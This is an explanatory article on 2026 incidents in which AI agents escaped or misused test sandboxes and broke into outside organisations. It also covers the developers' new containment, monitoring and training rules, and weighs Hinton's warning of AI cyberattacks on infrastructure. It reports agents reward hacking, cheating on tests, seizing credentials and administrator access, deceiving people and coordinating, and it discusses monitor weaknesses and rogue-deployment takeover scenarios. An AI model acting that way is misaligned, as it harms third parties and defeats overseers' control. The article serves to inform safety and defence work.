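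Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. If the first eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes two reviews of other Anthropic safety work but no findings from this investigation. The list also omits METR's August report on Hugging Face, so METR could have published findings elsewhere. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, so other researchers can check its analysis of that case without its permission.

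### Changing how models are tested

Both companies concluded that they had relied too heavily on one barrier. Under the August plan, OpenAI is limiting research systems to a short list of approved outside connections. Riskier work must run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that an agent that breaks through one still faces the other.

OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

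For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule may matter more than the monitoring, because on 27 June staff let ExploitGym continue after an alert, and they would now need a reason to do so.

Even if everyone meets these targets, up to an hour could pass between the system finding a problem and staff pausing the work. In July, an hour's delay would have been too long to stop agents sharing Hugging Face's credentials, which reached the message board within half an hour of the first successful attack, but pausing the work then would have prevented most of the spread, which took nearly 13 hours. OpenAI is working on ways to end a run automatically if nobody responds.

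The single incident process addresses another failure. Different teams had seen parts of the problem before July, but the responsible leaders had not understood it. OpenAI plans common rules for when staff must report misbehaviour, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart. It is also rewriting its safety framework, which belonged to a team it dissolved in July.

Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI published its technical report. The report lists many measures under "Changes made", but they include tools that OpenAI "is developing" to test its defences and shut down evaluations across the company.

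Anthropic's new rules are more closely tailored to its own incidents. It admitted that it had largely depended on outside testers setting up their environments correctly, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Keep hacking tests offline by default, and verify this before each one.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, without internet access and under close supervision.
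- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which systems the model may attack, and phrase limits as instructions.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The rule about instructions corrects the original prompts, which wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the connection works. The check that tasks are solvable would help in cases like that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had lost its target.

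Anthropic added a system to its internal tests that blocks attempts to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent internal tests for escapes. It found no model that had broken through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found set-up errors that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

The new rules for outside testers apply only to hacking tests, though Anthropic plans to extend them. Until it does, they would not cover a case like the one in October, when agents taking an alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website.

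### Changing how models are trained

OpenAI attributes the July attack partly to training that had rewarded cheating. It says it is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, such as the "GO" message that overrode one agent's doubts in July.

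The plan introduces thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training. Depending on severity, OpenAI would contain the problem at once, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. It will also test the alignment of models it never intends to release, such as the one behind the attack. The August report does not specify how much misbehaviour would trigger each response, so outsiders can't judge how strict the thresholds are.

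The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* approved of some of these steps but complained that OpenAI thinks "the problem is mostly prosaic". The complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI's plan includes changes to training as well as stronger sandboxes. But the plan's most specific commitments concern security and monitoring, and its promises about training are much harder for outsiders to check.

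Anthropic had started cleaning up its training before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, including addressing notes to a "reviewer" that its tasks had not mentioned. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the exercises in use and restored those only after fixing them.

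During some training, models had also been accidentally judged on their written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its thinking, which would make monitoring less useful. Anthropic has since added technical checks against such accidents.

Anthropic suspects that the clean-up prevented worse incidents. A model it deliberately trained on flawed exercises behaved much worse than the released ones, which gives this some support. But the company admits that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty exercises, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing them. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but that effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

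### OpenAI's two reassuring claims

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company bases this on running the monitors on records of the attack. The claim is plausible because the agents first reached the internet more than three days before the breach, and they often wrote openly that they were going out of bounds. OpenAI had similar monitors in July but was not using them on these tests.

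The result is weaker evidence about future attacks. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour in past runs. If the current system includes those improvements, the July attack is an easy test for it. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the system produces, which affects how seriously staff will take a real one. An earlier alert would not have helped if staff had responded to it as they did on 27 June.

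Anthropic similarly says that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters for Claude Code's more autonomous mode would have blocked two of them. Anthropic, too, tested its safeguards on attacks it already knew about.

OpenAI's other claim, that break-ins drop a hundredfold under its production settings, rests on preliminary experiments. The technical report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's software and system prompt in one passage, and to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can drop" by this much, so the figure may describe the best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI gives neither the rates it compared nor the number of runs.

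If the result holds, it mainly benefits OpenAI's customers, because the July tests ran without those protections. OpenAI now restricts prompts as well as network access when it restarts research work, which may bring some of the benefit to its own tests. It has not published a comparable figure for those settings.

### Evidence from the autumn

On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new ones. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new weaknesses. Both companies can now try to fix them, but the OpenAI findings mean that success on the July records was not enough to show that its monitoring was reliable.

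OpenAI's early changes did not end the problem, since some of the hacks it disclosed in September happened after it had added safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did poorly in AISI's simulated tests that month, which is also discouraging because OpenAI had said in August that it was already building many of its alignment improvements into its next generation of models.

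## How strongly do these episodes support Hinton's warning?

Hinton expected an AI-powered attack to disable a power or financial system by the end of 2027. The rogue episodes are evidence of what agents can do and how they behave, but the agents got onto the internet in quite different ways. The table leaves out the campaigns that people directed.

| Developer and episode | Route to outside systems | Cyber safeguards | Who noticed first | Known harm |
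|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Broke a control | Off or reduced | Hugging Face | Theft of credentials, source code and private files |
| OpenAI: contest entry on GitHub | Broke a control | Not stated | Not stated | Unauthorised public post |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Limited web access, apparently granted | Off | OpenAI, in a later review | Access to internal files, one test file written |
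| OpenAI: website in an Irregular test | Misconfiguration | Not stated | Not stated | Attack on a real website |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | Misconfiguration | Off | PyPI for the malicious package, otherwise Anthropic | Exposure of personal data, a deleted account, malicious code on 15 systems |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: AISI's tests | Access granted | Off | People outside the test | Deception of real people |
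| Meta: one break-in | Misconfiguration | Not stated | Irregular | Reported changes to an internal system |
| Google: three break-ins | Misconfiguration | Not stated | Irregular, apparently | Unauthorised access, reportedly no data taken |

Only the first two cases were sandbox escapes in the strict sense, and only the first led to a break-in at another organisation. Press coverage has often blurred these distinctions. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* opened by saying it seemed that "every frontier model has broken free of its constraints", then explained that the sandboxes in the Anthropic and Meta cases had been left connected to the internet. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, distinguishes more carefully between escapes and sandboxes that were left connected.

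Whether an agent escaped a sandbox or already had an open internet connection matters most for Hinton's warning about rogue agents, because the open-connection cases show only what agents do when nothing stops them. It matters little for attacks directed by people, since a criminal or a hostile state would give its agents internet access from the start. But the open-connection break-ins are poor evidence about well-defended targets, because most of them relied on weak passwords or exposed credentials.

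How the cases came to light is more worrying. No developer in the table caught its own agents while they were breaking into another organisation. AISI ended its runs while agents were still active, but the activity had already lasted up to three days.

### The case for alarm

OpenAI reads the Hugging Face attack much as Hinton does. In its August summary, it called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world, because agents had worked around technical controls and taken dangerous actions that no person directed. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon, and expects people to use them in attacks that are faster, larger and better coordinated than any by human hackers. Better training of OpenAI's own models would do little to prevent those attacks.

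OpenAI warned that agents can do these things "without proper safeguards", but someone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. In 2025 the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, according to the AI Security Institute, and the gap has since narrowed. If the lag is now about six months, hackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in early 2027, with most of a year left in Hinton's forecast. However, the institute warns that its comparison does not show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since February 2026.

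METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than OpenAI. She wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The figure is her personal judgement of how far the agents' behaviour had moved towards a takeover that would begin inside an AI company, not an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

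Cotra based this on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived people. She thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a "rogue deployment", AI systems running secretly on a company's computers outside its control. She expected the most advanced agents to be able to set one up within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but this forecast did not cover a takeover.

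The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that agents had already gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July. He thought the public evidence was consistent with a hidden deployment there, though he doubted that one existed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most concerned about the cooperation. He worries that AI systems coordinate better and move much faster than people.

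The least certain step in Cotra's argument is from cheating on a test to seeking lasting control. The agents were trying to get a passing score, but they collected credentials and administrator rights because these helped them cheat. Hinton had described this danger of harmful subgoals in September. Cotra's scenario is still a different disaster from his, because agents could take over an AI company's computers without affecting anyone's electricity.

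### The case for doubt

McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face attack was more about containment than about the attacker, and that the same was true of Anthropic's cases. He thinks the security basics of the past three decades still determine who gets hacked. Claude exploited common weaknesses, such as an exposed debugging page. He writes of AI and human attackers that "The controls that stop one stop the other." His mostly familiar advice is to expose fewer systems, control who can log in, and isolate agents properly.

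He is largely right about the Anthropic cases. Hugging Face is a harder case for his argument because the agents attacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face with zero-days, which no available update could have fixed. Stricter isolation would probably still have stopped them. But many organisations don't follow basic security practices, and AI makes that more dangerous. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this point on 3 November, the day the Guardian published its interview with Hinton. Horne said AI had not invented new ways to attack, but had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

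Horne and McKerchar agree that the weaknesses are old, but Horne still expects many more attacks. McKerchar's argument is a good guide to preventing a disaster, but it is reassuring only if organisations act on it in time. He also wants defenders to rehearse responding "at machine speed", which goes well beyond what many do now.

Evidence from real attacks supports Hinton's warning more than it did in September. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents'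 tools gave attackers no new capability. "Marked rise" is not a count, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Some critics suspect that the companies disclosed their incidents partly to advertise how powerful their models are. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calling OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like "quite an unimpressive marketing move". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* describes Anthropic's account as suspiciously flattering, because Anthropic stressed that Claude had not tried to escape and that the newest model had stopped by itself.

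The suspicion about tone is fair, and Anthropic later withdrew much of its favourable interpretation. But the main events don't depend on the companies' word. Hugging Face reported the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible, and Australian officials confirmed the flaw in the Medicare portal. Meta and Google did not volunteer their cases. If OpenAI meant its disclosure as an advertisement, the timing was poor. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington that week to argue for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

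Kolochenko also argued that the cheating showed new models were "getting dumber" because of poor training data. Later test results fit poorly with this claim. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that the agents had a legitimate goal and found a harmful way to pursue it, which is a better explanation. He concluded that the surrounding systems must enforce limits because developers can't rely on a model to respect them. McKerchar would probably agree with that remedy, but Jones treats the models' behaviour as a new problem in its own right.

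A stronger reason for doubt is that safeguards were off or reduced in every rogue case where the developer or tester has said how the models were set up. The cases are therefore weak evidence about products on sale. Those products have also improved. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

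That still leaves about one request in twelve, and a patient attacker can try many times. The attackers in the campaigns Anthropic described also did their damage with its public models, despite the safeguards. For rogue agents, it matters more that the summer's incidents began in tests of powerful models without safeguards. Developers will keep running such tests, so the same conditions will recur unless isolation and monitoring improve.

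### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes allowed part of a reactor core to melt, but the containment building held most of the radioactive material and nobody is known to have died. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators disabled protective systems for a safety test, and the reactor, which had a flawed design, exploded during the test. The accident killed about 30 people within months and spread fallout across Europe.

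The first half of Hinton's comparison holds up fairly well. According to 快科技, he regarded the Hugging Face attack as a dangerous warning and not yet the real disaster. The known harm was limited. People also missed warning signs before both the attack and the Three Mile Island accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's failure to act on signs that its models were already getting out of their test environments. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but a warning about it never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

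The summer's incidents also resemble Chernobyl in that both happened during tests in which people had deliberately switched off protections. A test meant to improve safety can be the most dangerous time to run a system, though this resemblance doesn't make the incidents as serious as Chernobyl.

The comparison with Three Mile Island is weaker because the harm was small for different reasons. The last barrier held at Three Mile Island, but the agents at Hugging Face had already got through OpenAI's barriers. The damage stayed limited largely because they were looking for information about a test and avoided destructive commands. Agents with a different goal might have used the same access to delete data or shut systems down. This is the best reason to take seriously the argument in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* that future harms could be far worse.

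AI is also riskier than nuclear power because it can be copied. A reactor accident begins at one plant, but thousands of copies of a model can attack different targets at once, and no one can recall a stolen or openly published model. Some people would also want to cause the disaster Hinton warns about, which isn't true of nuclear accidents. On the other hand, victims can often repair damage to software. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, while the area around Chernobyl is still restricted four decades later. A long blackout could kill people, but it would not leave land uninhabitable.

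The comparison does not support Hinton's date. The two nuclear accidents happened seven years apart, in different countries and with different reactor designs, and the first did not make the second more likely. The comparison also slightly weakens his political argument. US regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island even though nobody had died, so governments can respond to a warning before a catastrophe.

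### The December test

On 1 December AISI published a result that bears more directly on whether agents could attack a hardened target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult cyber range, which is a simulated network that a model must break into without help. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy had strong security controls and no attack route planted by its designers, unlike the range Claude Mythos Preview had beaten by April.

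Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

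GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every attempt, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The test didn't include the internal research model that led the attack in July, so it can't show whether the new models are better hackers than that model. They are clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling at the time.

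The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration also gave them more internal access than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do.

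AISI says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day attacks on many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. An attack on a national grid would need something closer to the first, which a simulated office network can't test.

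Irregular's tests on real software and hardware suggest that some limits remain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite".

The NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC also wants them to install security fixes within hours. That is hard for operators of industrial equipment, who often can't restart a machine whenever an update arrives.

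### From a hacked network to a blackout

A deliberate blackout would most likely come from a state or group that already wants to cause one. The rogue agents were trying to get test scores or statistics, and most of the known human attackers wanted secrets or money. AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

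An agent might also cause an outage by accident. OpenAI's agents overloaded the company's package service until it failed, and one of Claude's attacks ended when a real business's server stopped responding. But these were single services, and a similar accident would have to hit much more critical equipment to cause the disaster Hinton described.

The attacker would then have to get from ordinary office computers to the systems that control physical equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower range is more relevant to this step than Zero Energy, which does not simulate an energy company despite its name. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places like power stations and factories. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier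 model had solved it. AI therefore already has some of the skills for this step, though AISI's ranges have lacked the active defenders that an intruder may meet at a real power company.

Hugging Face was still able to spot and stop the attack, but only after the agents had gained administrator access to several clusters. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's September article. This adds to the attacker's advantage that Hinton described in August.

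Even a successful attack might cause only a short blackout. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but the electricity companies restored it within hours, partly by switching equipment by hand. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to disable many sites at once, damage equipment that is slow to replace, or keep breaking the systems as operators restored them. Large groups of agents might help most with the first of these, since the July agents worked on dozens of Hugging Face's machines in parallel, but none of the episodes involved physical damage.

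A week-long financial shutdown would be difficult for a similar reason. An attacker would have to stop systems that many banks share, such as those that settle payments, and defeat their backups. The Binance thieves only stole money from one institution, and none of the known agent attacks came close to a shutdown. Even so, Martin reported in September that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, had joined the officials warning about AI-driven cyberattacks.

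Some people who don't want to slow AI down also expect trouble. Platformer notes that investors who dismissed calls for a slowdown as self-serving had also predicted AI-related "grid outages" and "utility outages". These investors are not specialists in power systems, but they have little reason to exaggerate the danger to win support for regulation.

NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, is the closest official match to Hinton's forecast. It warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That period runs to November 2028, almost a year after the latest date in Hinton's forecast, and an attack on a power company may fail or cause only a brief interruption. The warning therefore supports his choice of target better than his date or the scale of the disaster. His best argument for an early date is the pace of improvement. AISI expected Zero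 Energy to challenge models for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used.
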